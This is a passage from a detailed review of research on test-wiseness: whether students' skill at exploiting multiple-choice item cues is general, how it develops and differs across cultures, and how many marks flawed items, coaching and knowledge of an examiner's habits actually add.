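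Some definitions of test-wiseness also include generality across subjects, which is what Millman tested. In 1983, Williams and Dolly defined test-wiseness as the ability to beat chance on a multiple-choice test whatever its content. Under that definition, a student who could beat chance only in history would not be test-wise.

### Across cues: low correlations and weak measures

In 1972, Diamond and Evans gave 95 sixth-graders a test with five kinds of cue: correct answers that were longer than the other options, correct answers that resembled the question, sweeping words, grammatical mismatches, and options that meant the same thing. Scores on the five cues correlated only weakly, from 0.02 to 0.33, whereas a single general skill should have made children who were good at using one cue good at using the others. They concluded that test-wiseness is specific to particular cues and is more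 a property of flawed tests than a trait of the people who take them.

The correlations with intelligence were similarly uneven. Intelligence test scores correlated moderately with the use of stem resemblances, sweeping words and grammar, but not with the use of long keys or similar options. A child needs some command of language to notice that an option doesn't fit the grammar of the stem, but can see which option is longest without reading it.

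Short tests can make related skills look unrelated, however. If luck decides much of each score, the scores will not correlate well even when the skills behind them do. Classical test theory gives the size of the effect:

*observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)*

If children's skill at using answer length as a clue correlated perfectly with their skill at using grammatical clues, but each subtest had a reliability of 0.3, the two scores would correlate at only 0.3. If Diamond and Evans's subtests were about that reliable, their highest correlation, 0.33, would be consistent with a single skill. The lowest, 0.02, is harder to explain this way, although with only 95 children a correlation can easily be off by 0.2 in either direction.

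Measures of a single cue often have reliabilities of 0.3 or lower. Hampton, Koehler and Slakter (1970), in *Grade Level, Sex, and Selected Aspects of Test-Wiseness*, measured the use of four cues among students in grades 5 to 11. By Yang's account, the median reliabilities in one sample of 1,070 students were 0.46 for similar options, 0.31 for stem resemblances, 0.25 for absurd options and 0.08 for sweeping words, a level at which scores are almost pure noise. Rogers and Bateson's four subtests had reliabilities from 0.16 to 0.36. Reliabilities were higher on Woodley's 1973 test, which had 30 items and covered three cues. They ranged from 0.44 to 0.63 among 259 adult students at an insurance institute. Bajtelsmit's 1975 test had ten items for each of five cues, and its subtests had reliabilities from 0.49 to 0.77 among 56 undergraduates.

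Subtest length is only part of the problem. Most of the students Rogers and Bateson interviewed narrowed the options before guessing when they were unsure. A student who does this will still get some items right and some wrong by luck, so the answers look inconsistent even though the skill is not. Weak language ability can have the same effect. Allan tried out a test on 51 first-year college students in Hong Kong in 1992, and its subtest on similar options had a reliability of only 0.19, compared with 0.71 for the subtest on grammatical cues. Allan thought the students' English was too limited for them to recognise synonyms.

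Millman's tests were unreliable too. Their reliabilities averaged 0.53 for the high-school sample and 0.38 for the college sample, where some were zero. These figures give little evidence about whether test-wiseness is a single trait, though Yang cites them as a sign that it may not be. They describe how consistently Millman measured each skill, not how closely the skills were related, and a measure with zero reliability can correlate with others only by chance.

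The reliability of a total score can also be used to estimate how much the skills overlap, because a total is more reliable when its parts correlate. One can calculate what the reliability would be if the skills were unrelated, compare it with the actual figure, and work out how strongly the skills would have to correlate to explain the difference. The estimates below assume that every cue had the same number of items and the same spread of scores. The last column corrects for the unreliability of the subtests.

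| Test | Average reliability for a single cue | Reliability of the total if the skills were unrelated | Actual reliability of the total | Implied correlation between skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hampton and colleagues, grades 5 to 11 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Woodley, adults | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.73 | about 0.7 |
| Rogers and Bateson, grade 12 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 | about 0.3 |

These figures are rough, but in all three tests the total score is more reliable than it would be if the skills were unrelated. The implied correlations are also well below 1. Together, these results fit a set of partly related skills better than a single skill or a collection of unrelated ones.

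### Two groups of cues, or one

In 1990, Miller, Fuqua and Fagley used factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions that could explain the correlations among scores on Gibb's seven subtests. They analyzed results from 181 undergraduates and found two factors. The first, which they called "overt cues", covered stem resemblances, precise keys, long keys and grammar. The second, "subtle cues", covered absurd options, sweeping words and answers given away by other items. They used varimax rotation, which keeps the factors uncorrelated, so the analysis could not show whether students who were good with one group of cues also tended to be good with the other.

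In 1994, Harmon, Morse and Morse tested the two-factor solution on 173 other undergraduates, this time allowing the factors to correlate. The correlation was 0.72, so the two groups of skills shared about half their variance. A one-factor model also fitted these data, but when they reanalysed the 1990 data, only the two-factor model fitted. Of the two samples, then, only the 1990 one supports two related skills over one.

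Two of the seven cues, stem resemblances and sweeping words, fitted neither model in the newer sample. Scores on both were close to chance, so most of these students were probably not using the cues. When everybody is guessing, differences between students' scores are due to luck, and luck on one subtest doesn't predict success on another. Stem resemblances also failed to fit in the reanalysis.

Rogers and Yang suggested in 1996 that the cues in the first group work without any knowledge of the subject, while those in the second require partial knowledge. This fits most of the cues, such as long correct answers in the first group and absurd options in the second. The exception is sweeping words, which Miller and colleagues' analysis put in the second group even though a candidate can spot "always" and "never" without knowing anything about the subject. Subject knowledge may still help a candidate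 judge whether a particular "always" makes a statement false.

Reading ability, rather than a skill specific to tests, may explain the overlap between cues. Diamond and Evans, Rowley in 1974 and Bajtelsmit in 1975 all found high correlations between test-wiseness and verbal achievement, in samples that ranged from schoolchildren to adults. A careful reader is more likely to notice a faulty article, a repeated word and a pair of synonyms, and will therefore do well on all three subtests. The evidence for a link with general intelligence is weaker. In 1965, Ardiff found that intelligence had a correlation with test-wiseness of 0.51 among 44 third-graders and −0.01 among 48 sixth-graders. To establish that test-wiseness is a general skill, researchers would have to show that the cue skills still correlate among people who read equally well.

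Studies that define test-wiseness more broadly also find more dimensions. In 1985 Benson studied 520 children in grades 4 to 6, looking at their use of time, care in avoiding errors and motivation as well as their guessing and use of cues. Benson found four factors and provisionally labelled them thoroughness, preparation, achievement motivation and perseverance. Their correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.57. Nguyen (2003), in *Constructing a New Theoretical Framework for Test Wiseness*, asked people about their knowledge of test-taking strategies and found eleven dimensions. Motivation and perseverance are not ways of using cues, so neither result gives much evidence about whether a student who notices that the correct option is longer than the others also notices grammatical clues.

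Researchers still disagree. In *Development of test-taking strategies scale*, Tunç and Şenel (2021) noted that decades of work had produced no agreement on the dimensions of test-taking strategies. In *Exploring the psychometric properties of the Testwiseness Rating Scale*, Ocheni and Wind (2026) tested one of the newest instruments on 300 students. Their scale again covers a broad range of skills, including managing time, eliminating options, and using patterns among the options and grammatical errors.

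### What training on one cue does for another

Training experiments can test the generality of test-wiseness more directly than correlations can. Students who learn to use some cues should also improve on untaught cues if test-wiseness is one skill, but only on the taught cues if it consists of separate skills.

Smith's experiment on convergence comes closest to this design, because the comparison group learned other test-taking skills. Those lessons evidently did not help students as much on the SAT verbal items. The students who learned about convergence could apply it to new, professionally written items as well as practice questions, but this ability seems to have depended on being told about that particular cue.

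Other comparisons show only that training works. Nursing and medical students taught test-taking skills made significant gains on the six-cue test in *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students*, and Gibb's trained students outscored the untrained ones. A higher total could come from improvement on every cue or from large improvements on a few. It is evidence of transfer only if the test included cues that the lessons did not cover.

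Gibb's results hint at why test-wiseness may look like a general skill. The reliability of the whole test was 0.72 in the untrained group and 0.90 in the trained group. For a 70-item test, this implies that the average correlation between items was about three times as high after training. The most likely explanation is that some students took the lesson seriously and began to look for every cue it covered, while others did not. A student's scores on different cues would then rise together or stay low together. A set of skills can therefore look more like one skill when people learn them together, and a student who picks up cues one at a time from school tests may learn them much less evenly.

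### Growth and persistence through the school years

Hampton and colleagues measured students' use of four cues and found that older students did better on all of them. Scores rose roughly linearly from grade 5 to grade 11, and boys and girls did not differ. But the study compared students of different ages at one time, so the older students might have differed from the younger ones in other ways. For example, weaker students might have left school.

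Crehan and colleagues avoided this problem in their longitudinal study by testing the same students twice. Scores rose significantly in four of the five comparisons. This is consistent with their finding that test-wiseness is stable, because stability here means that students largely keep their places relative to one another. A later study by Crehan, Gross and Slakter in 1978 covered eight years. Test-wiseness again increased with grade, and large differences between individuals persisted into high school.

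It is less clear when growth in test-wiseness stops. Hampton and colleagues saw a steady rise up to grade 11, but Yang, summarising their work together with the first longitudinal study, places most of the growth between grades 5 and 8. Sarnacki thought that experience of tests, maturity and the wish to do well bring high-school students to a common level, after which they improve little. However, large individual differences persist, which counts against a common level.

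The skills may also develop at different rates. Yang reports that in the 1970 study, average scores on the similar-options and sweeping-words subtests rose with grade, as did the reliability of both subtests. *Grade, Sex, Intelligence, Achievement, Risk Taking and Test Wiseness* (1984), a study of 589 pupils at four schools in Taipei, found that grade was related to only some parts of test-wiseness. If a single ability were maturing, pupils would probably improve on all the cues at about the same time. They may instead learn each cue when it starts to appear in their tests, or when they read well enough to notice it.

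For the 1970 test as a whole, the median reliability was 0.44 across all seven grades but 0.63 in grades 9 to 11. Younger children may have been guessing on many items, while older ones had settled into habits they applied more consistently. This would also help explain the low correlations that Diamond and Evans found among sixth-graders. The strongest evidence for separate skills comes from children early in this development, and the evidence for closely related skills comes from college students and adults.

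Persistence doesn't settle whether the skill is general. A student could for years be good at noticing when the correct option is longer than the others and bad at noticing grammatical clues, and their total score would be as stable as if both depended on one ability. Test-wiseness may also weaken after people leave school. Bajtelsmit found that adults had the same kinds of test-taking skills as students but used them less well, and suggested that they were out of practice, which would mean that test-wiseness lasts as long as people keep taking tests.

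### Across item formats

The claim that test-wiseness is specific to item format has the least evidence, because nearly every measure uses multiple-choice questions. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to measure cue use in several formats and check whether the same people did well in each. Sarnacki objected to definitions that restrict test-wiseness to multiple-choice items and argued that it affects other types of test.

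The claim that test-wiseness is specific to a format is partly true by logic. Essay and short-answer questions have no options to compare or eliminate. The cues in Part II of Millman, Bishop and Ebel's taxonomy are mostly features of a list of options, so the skill of using them cannot transfer to questions without one. But their advice on keeping to a schedule, reading the question closely and working out what the examiner wants applies to almost any exam. Whether test-wiseness is specific to a format therefore depends heavily on whether one uses Gibb's narrow definition or a broad one.

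In 1966 Millman and Setijadi compared American and Indonesian students on three types of algebra item. The Indonesian students had never met multiple-choice questions. The experimenters taught them the mechanics of choosing an answer, but the Americans still had an advantage on the multiple-choice items. This suggests that long experience of a format teaches students something that a short introduction does not. The Americans may have learned to check the options against the problem, for instance by substituting each value into an equation, which is faster than solving it and does not exploit any flaw in the item.

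Vernon had reached a different conclusion in 1962 after studying 183 British and American students. He held that familiarity with particular item formats could not account for their different scores in reading comprehension. Both studies can be right, since the British students may have been more familiar with the format than the Indonesian students were, and algebra problems may give more scope for working backwards from the options than questions about a passage do. The size of the format effect is uncertain from these two studies.

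### Students in Taiwan and the word "always"

Skills that students learn from tests should depend on the tests they take. In 1973 Lo and Slakter compared 131 twelfth-graders in a city in northern Taiwan with Americans of the same age. The Taiwanese students scored significantly lower on all four cues in the test. They tended to choose options with sweeping words such as "always" or "never", which American students are advised to reject. Wu and Slakter found the same tendency in 1978 among 336 students in grades 5, 8 and 11 from rural and urban schools.

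One explanation is that these students were test-wise about different tests. If teachers in Taiwan tended to write correct answers as firm general statements, perhaps taken directly from a textbook, a student would do well to choose the option with "always". The American scoring would then treat a useful local habit as a lack of skill. This is a conjecture, which a count of such answers in Taiwanese school tests from the period could confirm or refute. It does not explain why the students also did worse on the other three cues.

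The other explanation is translation. Lo and Slakter, and later Wu and Slakter, used instruments translated from English into Chinese, which Yang regards as a major threat to both comparisons. A word that sounds suspiciously absolute in English may sound ordinary in translation, and a word shared by the stem and the key may become two different words. These changes could easily explain lower scores on all four cues. They explain a preference for the sweeping options less well, because students who miss a hint should choose those options about as often as the others. A translation that made them sound more authoritative could still have produced the preference, and the second study doesn't rule this out because it also used translated material.

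Yang later tested 390 students at an institute in Shanghai in English, which avoids the translation problem, and included three items with sweeping words to check the earlier finding. About 70% or more of the students could use the cues from absurd, similar and opposite options. Yang does not list sweeping words or resemblances to the stem among the cues that reached that level. This is compatible with the earlier finding but far from confirms it, because a student can fail to reject "always" without preferring it. The students also differed from those in Taiwan in important ways. They were about 23 on average, had or would soon have a university degree, and were taking an advanced course to prepare for the Test of English as a Foreign Language.

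Canadian evidence suggests that test-wiseness scores depend on language or on experience with local tests, but it doesn't show which. Man's *Cross-cultural study of test-wiseness* compared Chinese and Canadian students. According to Yang's summary, foreign students from China scored lower than Canadians on absurd options, similar options, stem resemblances and guessing, while Chinese immigrants did not differ from Canadians. Man attributed the foreign students' lower scores to weaker English, but the immigrants may also have had more time to get used to Canadian tests. Under either explanation, Chinese students in general are unlikely to lack the skill.

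Translation matters less when comparing students' willingness to guess. Wu and Slakter found that Chinese students took more risks on tests in higher grades, whereas American students took fewer. Chinese students in every grade took a translated test, so translation alone cannot easily explain the difference between older and younger students. The Taipei study also found that risk-taking tended to rise with grade. Wu and Slakter thought the cause was teaching, since high schools were preparing students for highly competitive college entrance examinations.

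## How many marks test-wiseness is worth on real exams

A student can be good at using cues in every subject and still gain few marks from them, because a cue adds a mark only when it appears in an item the student would otherwise have got wrong. The effect of test-wiseness on a student's score is the number of marks the student would lose without it. Researchers can't observe this directly, because a student can't sit the same exam both with and without the skill. They have instead compared flawed items with sound ones, and coached students with uncoached ones.

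### From a score to a payoff

Rogers and Bateson's division of a score into known answers, blind guesses, answers from cues and educated guesses makes it possible to calculate the payoff on an imaginary exam. Suppose a student knows the answers to 50 of 100 four-option items, and wrong answers carry no penalty. Blind guessing on the other 50 adds 12.5 marks on average, for a total of 62.5. Now suppose 20 of those 50 items are susceptible, and test-wiseness lets the student strike out two wrong options in each. The student gets half of the 20 right by guessing between the remaining two options, and a quarter of the other 30 by guessing blindly:

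*50 known + 10 from educated guesses + 7.5 from blind guesses = 67.5*

Test-wiseness is then worth five marks. If the cues identified the key outright in all 20 items, it would be worth 15.

Candidates also misread cues, which reduces the gain. If the student in the example eliminated the correct answer in one susceptible item in five, the success rate on those items would fall from 50% to 40%, and the gain would fall from five marks to three. Yang saw such mistakes in interviews with 23 test-wise and 17 test-naive candidates, chosen for their high or low scores on a test of test-wiseness. One item asked about Wordsworth's poem "The Prelude" and offered absurd options about a Model-T Ford, emerging African nations and Hemingway. Two test-wise students rejected the correct answer because it seemed too trivial. Three others chose the African nations because "prelude" seemed to go with "emerging".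 Only 9 of the 23 test-wise students got the item right, compared with 2 of the 17 test-naive students.

The marks a student gains from test-wiseness also depend on how much they know. In the table, the share of susceptible items stays at 40% and only the number of answers the student knows changes.

| Items known | Score with blind guessing | Payoff if every cue is usable | Payoff if using a cue takes partial knowledge |
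|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 40 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 62.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 80 | 85 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 95 | 96.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If every cue is usable, the gain falls steadily as mastery rises, because cues can help on fewer items. But many cues require partial knowledge, so a student who knows nothing about the subject can use few of them. The right-hand column assumes that the share of susceptible items on which students can use cues equals the share of the exam they know, so someone who knows 50 answers can use half the cues. The gain is then greatest in the middle of the range. Real exams probably lie between these two cases, because some cues, such as which option is longest, require no knowledge of the subject. Angoff's 1989 analysis of 10,000 SAT verbal results, which Yang cites, fits the idea that knowledge matters, since success in guessing from partial knowledge rose with ability.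 That success also depended on how willing a person was to guess.

The calculation follows Rogers and Bateson's model, in which a skilled candidate tries to answer from knowledge first and looks for cues only when that fails. Yang's students did not always follow this order. The test-wise ones also eliminated options to check answers they thought they knew. In the listening section of the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), most students in both groups read the options before the recording began, to predict the question and listen for the relevant words.

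Checking the other options may save marks that the calculation leaves out. On one reading item, 11 of the 17 test-naive students said they knew the answer, but only 8 got it right. Only 2 of the 23 test-wise students said they knew it, yet 22 of the 23 got it right. A student who is wrongly sure of an answer has no reason to look at the other options again.

### Exams on which susceptible items were easier

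Rogers and Bateson's 1991 study of 936 final-year students in British Columbia is the best-known evidence that students gain marks from cues on real exams. They judged 43% to 80% of the multiple-choice items to be susceptible to test-wiseness, depending on which of six provincial school-leaving exams they examined. Students scored 9.2% to 18.4% higher on the susceptible items than on the others. If these figures are percentage points and the whole difference came from cues, the average student would have gained roughly 4 to 15 marks per 100 items.

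Yang asked the same question about the TOEFL, using a practice test that had earlier served as a real one. The 390 Chinese candidates did better on susceptible items in both sections that Yang examined:

| Section | Susceptible items | Average score on them | Average score on the other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | 24 of 50 | 69.6% | 62.5% |
| Reading | 32 of 50 | 80.4% | 76.1% |

Both differences were statistically significant but small in marks. A gain of 7.1 percentage points on 24 items is 1.7 marks, and a gain of 4.3 percentage points on 32 items is 1.4 marks. Even if cues caused the entire difference, they gave the average candidate about three extra right answers in 100 questions.

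The susceptible items may have been easier for other reasons, as Yang acknowledges. One possible reason is how Yang chose them. Yang and a second judge first tried to answer each question from its options alone, and kept the items on which they agreed. Yang then confirmed the choices using the candidates' responses, looking among other things for distractors that unusually few people had picked. An item with a distractor that hardly anyone picks is likely to be easy, whether candidates reject that distractor because of a cue or because they understand the English.

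In one listening item, a man in a long queue asks whether any tickets will be left, and a woman replies that she doubts it and guesses they will end up at the second show. The correct answer is that they will have to go to a later show. One wrong option is that they won't have to wait much longer, which Yang treats as the opposite of the correct answer. Another is that everyone in the queue already has a ticket. Only one of the 390 candidates chose that option, and 86% chose the correct answer. A test-wise candidate could have narrowed the options, but anyone who understood the woman's reply didn't need to.

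Test-wiseness helped candidates hardly any more on the susceptible items than on the others, which suggests that they made little use of cues. Scores on Yang's test of test-wiseness correlated at 0.30 with scores on both kinds of listening item. In the reading section, the correlations were 0.38 for susceptible items and 0.34 for the rest, which was not a significant difference. The low reliability of Yang's test (0.37) would have lowered all four correlations, but it doesn't explain why each pair was so similar. Test-wise candidates seem to have done better on the whole exam, perhaps because they knew more English.

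The interviews are also inconclusive. Yang gave the 40 interviewed students 22 TOEFL items. The test-wise students scored an average of about 17 percentage points higher on the 14 items Yang had classed as susceptible to test-wiseness, and about 12 points higher on the other eight. Yang later concluded that only three of those eight were free of cues, and nearly everyone answered those three correctly, which left little room for a difference. Yang also had no separate measure of the students' English, and some students remembered items from the test they had taken about ten days earlier.

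Some of what Yang counted as test-wiseness looks like ordinary comprehension. In a talk about prehistoric people in the Nevada desert, the speaker says that a cave was too dark and dusty to live in. Candidates had to choose the reason people didn't live there, and the correct answer was "Lack of light made it impossible". Fourteen of the 23 test-wise students heard the word "dark" and matched it to "lack of light". Yang recorded this as using a resemblance between the stem and an option. But knowing that a dark place lacks light is part of knowing English, which a listening test is supposed to reward. Of the 56 susceptible items, only three had an option that resembled the stem, and one relied on convergence. The most common cue was an absurd option, and candidates usually have to understand an option before they can reject it as absurd.

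### Flawed items that were harder

Some of the strongest evidence that flawed exam items lower students' marks comes from medical schools. Downing (2005), in *The Effects of Violating Standard Item Writing Principles on Tests and Students*, studied four basic science exams. Three judges who had not seen the results classed 100 of the 219 items as flawed and the rest as sound. The teachers had set a pass mark for every item in advance, so Downing could work out how many students would have passed on the sound items alone and on the flawed items alone.

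| Exam | Average score, sound items | Average score, flawed items | Pass rate, sound items | Pass rate, flawed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 71% | 94% | 89% |
| B | 81% | 74% | 94% | 92% |
| C | 73% | 58% | 85% | 50% |
| D | 69% | 69% | 72% | 73% |

Downing was somewhat surprised, because medical students have taken many multiple-choice exams and are presumably very test-wise. The types of flaw explain much of the result, because these exams contained few cues for students to use, however good they may have been at using them. About two-thirds of the flawed items had unfocused or negatively worded stems, and most of the rest had "all of the above", "none of the above" or combined options such as "A and B". Downing's list contains no grammatical slips or correct answers that were longer than the other options.

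Of the 749 exam results, 102 were passes on the sound items but fails on the flawed ones, and 30 were the reverse. Downing concluded that flawed items alone may have wrongly failed as many as 10% to 15% of students. That figure is probably too high. Each set had between 14 and 45 items, so the two sets would often have given different results by chance, even without flaws. Students' actual results also depended on all the items together, and some of the 102 will have passed the whole exam. Exam C accounted for 62 of the net loss of 72 passes on the flawed items. Its flawed items may also have covered harder material, since Downing compared different questions rather than two versions of the same question.

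Exam C shows why a small gain can still matter. Its flawed items had an average score of 58% and a pass mark of 59%, so a large group of students was close to the pass mark. A few marks can decide whether a borderline student passes, though they make little difference to someone scoring 85%.

### The same question with and without a flaw

To measure a flaw's effect, researchers need to test students on the same question with and without it. For *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance*, Pham, Besanko and colleagues (2018) wrote 100 such pairs, ten for each of ten flaws, and used them in a mock exam for 263 medical students at the University of Adelaide. One group saw the flawed versions for five of the flaws and the sound versions for the other five, and the other group saw the reverse. Two pairs had copying errors, which left 98.

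| Flaw | Sound version | Flawed version | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negatively phrased question | 50.3% | 60.7% | +10.4 |
| Person's name in a medical term gives a clue | 63.0% | 71.3% | +8.3 |
| Implausible distractors | 47.0% | 51.5% | +4.5 |
| Key is the longest option | 61.9% | 66.2% | +4.4 |
| Excess wording | 57.5% | 61.3% | +3.9 (not significant) |
| Options out of order | 48.7% | 47.2% | −1.5 (not significant) |
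| "None of the above" or "all of the above" | 51.8% | 49.4% | −2.4 (not significant) |
| Stem lacks direction | 60.9% | 58.2% | −2.8 (not significant) |
| Two options form a pair | 54.0% | 50.4% | −3.6 (not significant) |
| Main idea is in the options, not the stem | 64.0% | 50.8% | −13.1 |

Three of the four flaws that Pham and colleagues expected to help students did so. The exception was a pair of similar-looking options, which is supposed to be a clue that one of the two is the key. In one item about how to confirm that a breathing tube is in the right place, the flawed version offered both the oxygen in the patient's breath and the carbon dioxide, which is correct. A student who noticed the pair could have guessed between the two, but items with this flaw were, if anything, slightly harder than the sound versions. Perhaps a distractor that closely resembles the key misleads as many half-informed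 students as it helps.

Negative phrasing made items easier, though the researchers had predicted the opposite. They suggest that when a question asks which option is *not* true, writers often make the false one too obvious. A rule that counts every negative stem as a source of confusion would therefore have been wrong about these items.

The figure for long keys is uncertain. It only just reached statistical significance, and Pham and colleagues ran ten tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, so one or two weak effects could be due to chance. The students who saw the long keys were also all in one group, which scored slightly higher than the other on both halves of the exam. The results for names that gave a clue, negative phrasing and ideas placed in the options were much clearer. But each flaw was tested on only ten items, and when the researchers treated the items as a sample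 of all possible items, none of the ten flaws had a significant effect on difficulty.

The experiment nonetheless allows a rough estimate for a whole exam. In the veterinary exams Rush and colleagues examined, 21% of the items had an overly long correct answer and 23% had implausible distractors. If each flaw raised the average score on an item by about 4.5 percentage points, as in Adelaide, together they would add about two marks in 100. This average includes students who never noticed the cues. If only half the students used them, each of those students would gain about four marks.

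The confusing flaws could take those marks away. In the same veterinary exams, 17% of the items had options that formed a series of true-or-false statements, which closely resembles the flaw of leaving the main idea to the options. If this lowered scores on each of those items by 13 points, the exam average would fall by about two marks. An exam could therefore have many flaws, some of them useful to a test-wise student, and still have the same average score as a flawless one.

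*The Cognitive Cost of Poor Item Design* (Moore, 2026), a much larger comparison, also starts from this kind of cancellation. Moore used software to look for 19 flaws in 1,230 items from the United States medical licensing exam, a university database course and a Chinese platform for third-grade mathematics. He separated flaws that give cues from those that confuse, expecting cues to make items quicker and easier and confusion to make them slower and harder. The confusing flaws slowed people down by 14% to 29%. The cue-giving flaws had no significant effect on time in any of the three sets, and the estimates pointed towards slower answers.

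In the two sets where Moore had students' results, cues didn't make items significantly easier either. The licensing exam result is the most telling, because about 30% of the items had a cue-giving flaw, the candidates had strong reasons to use every advantage, and about 300 or more of them had answered each item. But the software detects patterns in the text, such as a word that the stem shares with the key, and a pattern may be too faint for anyone to use. Moore also had only averages for each item. If one candidate in ten gained 20 points from a cue, the average would rise by two points, which is easy to miss among items that differ in subject matter.

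An average can also hide a flaw's effect on particular groups of students. Researchers led by Marisol Lopez gave a physiology test to 85 students in medicine, dentistry and medical science, according to Boston University's *New Study Highlights the Importance of Careful Multiple-Choice Question Construction* (2026). The number of flaws in a question didn't affect its overall difficulty, but questions with more flaws had a greater effect on low-performing students, who had particular trouble with unclear stems. The researchers think that strong students are better at handling badly written questions. Pham and colleagues cite earlier work that found the opposite: flawed items lowered the scores of high achievers but not of low achievers. The mix of flaws could account for the disagreement, because a cue may help a weak student but is little help to a strong one, while either may lose a mark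 to an ambiguous stem.

### Answering reading questions without the passage

Researchers can also measure how well candidates do with the items alone by removing the passage from a reading test. Katz and colleagues did this with SAT questions in 1990, and their students scored well above the 20% expected from blind guessing among five options.

These scores overstate how many marks test-wiseness adds in a real exam, because candidates there have the passage. Suppose a candidate can answer 70 of 100 such questions from the passage, and that working from the questions and options raises their success rate on the other 30 from 20% to 40%. They gain six marks, even though they might get 40 right without the passage. The gain is small because most of the questions a person could answer without the passage are ones they would have answered correctly with it.

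How test-wise students find answers matters as well as how many marks they gain. Powers and Leung's students looked for answers that fit the other questions about a passage. To do this, a person has to work out from scraps of text what the passage was about, which takes much of the skill that a reading test measures. Other answers come from general knowledge. One TOEFL question in Yang's study asked which of four steps a passage did *not* describe as necessary after the American Civil War. Two test-wise students chose "increasing taxes" because raising taxes after a war seemed absurd to them. They were right, although Yang had classed the question as free of cues.

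### What coaching adds

Courses that prepare students for the SAT teach test-taking tricks to people who then sit the real exam, so their effects give a more practical estimate of how much such tricks raise scores. The raw gains are misleading because most students who retake the test improve without coaching, and those who pay for a course may differ from others in motivation and schooling. In 1999 Powers and Rock compared coached and uncoached students from a national survey and adjusted for such differences. They put the effect of coaching at around ten points on the verbal section and somewhat more, though less than 30, on the mathematics section, each scored from 200 to 800. The verbal section then had 78 questions, so ten points came to little more than one extra right answer. In a 2009 review of the research, Briggs put the average effect at about 30 points for both sections together,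 far below the gains of 100 points or more that some companies advertised.

These small gains don't all come from test-taking tricks. Pike's division of a score into content and test-wiseness also applies to gains from coaching, since courses teach algebra and vocabulary as well as when to guess. The larger gain in mathematics suggests that content accounts for a good part of the total. Many cues lie in wording and grammar, so a course that mainly taught students to exploit them should have raised verbal scores at least as much. Some of the mathematics gain may also come from methods such as trying each option in an equation, which work even when the item has no flaw. Smith's experiment on convergence shows that a lesson on one cue can raise scores on SAT verbal items, but the coaching results suggest that such lessons add little to an ordinary candidate's total.

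Coaching studies measure only what a course adds to the skill students already have. An uncoached American teenager has taken multiple-choice tests for years and probably knows the common tricks. The benefit of having test-wiseness rather than none could therefore be considerably larger than the effect of a course. The benefit could also be larger on tests written by classroom teachers, who have less time than the SAT's makers to find and remove cues.

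TOEFL preparation raises the same problem of comparison. Yang quotes a brochure in which a Chinese language school stated that 70% to 80% of its students finished their courses in three to six months and scored 600, well above what most North American universities required. Yang reasoned that general English proficiency takes longer to develop, so the gains probably depended more on test-taking skills. But the brochure gives no starting scores or comparison group. Students who enrol in an advanced course may already be close to 600, and months of full practice tests also teach some English.

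### Too little test-wiseness or too much

Ebel, who co-wrote the 1965 definition, thought that students with too little test-wiseness cause more measurement error than students with too much, and Pike agreed. On this view, the typical problem is a student who knows the material but fails to show it, rather than a clever student who gets marks for things they don't know.

The worked example supports them if test-wiseness includes knowing when to guess. A student who knows 50 answers and leaves the rest blank scores 50, while one who guesses the rest blindly scores 62.5 on average. The student who doesn't guess loses 12.5 marks, more than twice the five that the test-wise student gained from cues. Some candidates do lose marks this way, like the low scorers who left items blank on the TOEFL. The studies of cues also support them, because the gains they suggest for the average student are mostly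 small. Students who lack the skill also stand out more when nearly everyone else has some. About 81% of Yang's candidates scored higher on the test of test-wiseness than chance could easily explain, so the remaining fifth were at a disadvantage.

Downing's results and the Boston study support Ebel and Pike less directly. Students lose marks on confusing items, and weaker students may lose the most, but it is odd to call this a lack of skill when the fault is in the question. Downing's medical students were experienced test-takers and still did worse on three of the four exams. More test-wiseness might have helped them understand an unfocused stem, but nobody has tested this.

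The claim also depends on how well the test is written. On the SAT, where cues are few and faint, a student can lose more by pacing poorly or being reluctant to guess than by missing the cues. Rogers and Bateson judged up to 80% of the items on a provincial exam to be susceptible to test-wiseness, and a teacher's own test may contain cruder cues. If cues gave away the answers to 20 of the 50 unknown items in the worked example, they would be worth 15 marks, more than the 12.5 that the most cautious student loses by leaving all 50 blank.

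## Students who learn one examiner's habits, and essays written for the marking scheme

University students, unlike most people who sit national exams, often know who wrote their exam, because the lecturer who teaches a course commonly sets and marks its exam too. They can therefore study that person's preferences along with the subject. Millman, Bishop and Ebel's taxonomy covers this in its advice on working out the test maker's intent. In *Up to the Mark* (1974), Miller and Parlett described how some students at the University of Edinburgh studied their examiners' preferences.

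### Law students and their examiners

In the relevant part of their study, Miller and Parlett interviewed and observed 30 of the 34 students in a law class preparing for final honours exams, gave them questionnaires, and analysed documents. In *The hidden curriculum revisited*, a critical review of research on how assessment affects learning, Joughin (2010) considers the methods rigorous and well documented. Miller and Parlett sorted the students by their attention to "cues", meaning hints from staff about the exam rather than features of a test item. Five were cue-seekers, who went to staff to find out what interested them and what was likely to come up. Eleven were cue-conscious; they noticed hints but did not go looking for them. The other 14 were cue-deaf and simply worked hard.

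*Conditions Under Which Assessment Supports Students' Learning* (Gibbs and Simpson, 2005) quotes one of the book's cue-seekers, who was "positive there is an examination game". This student read the old exam papers, noticed which themes recurred, remembered the professor saying that the next exam would be much like the last, and dropped a good part of the course. A cue-deaf student, by contrast, planned to revise everything.

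The advantage can be large. Suppose a course has 20 topics, and the exam asks about eight of them and requires four answers. A student who prepares ten topics at random has about a one in three chance of finding fewer than four of them on the paper. A student who knows that six topics always come up can prepare only those and be sure of four answers, after learning 30% of the course instead of 50%. The examiner reads four good essays and cannot tell how little else the student knows. Hints are not always a flaw, however, because a lecturer may hint at a topic that is central to the subject, and a student who takes that hint is learning what matters.

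Miller and Parlett reported that cue-conscious students "tended to get upper seconds" and cue-deaf students lower seconds, the two middle classes of a British honours degree. Gibbs, in *53 Powerful Ideas All Teachers Should Know About*, adds that the cue-seekers got firsts, the top class, and that the cue-deaf tried to study everything until it became impossible and then grew discouraged and anxious. This fits the idea that hints help students spend their time well. But students who understand the law better may also recognise hints more easily, and they would have done better than the others even without hints. With only five cue-seekers, one or two unusual people could change the result for that group.

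Joughin points out that the students were an elite group in a single discipline who had unusually close contact with staff, and that nobody had replicated the study. Other writers often cite the study as evidence that students generally seek or notice cues, although the largest group was cue-deaf.

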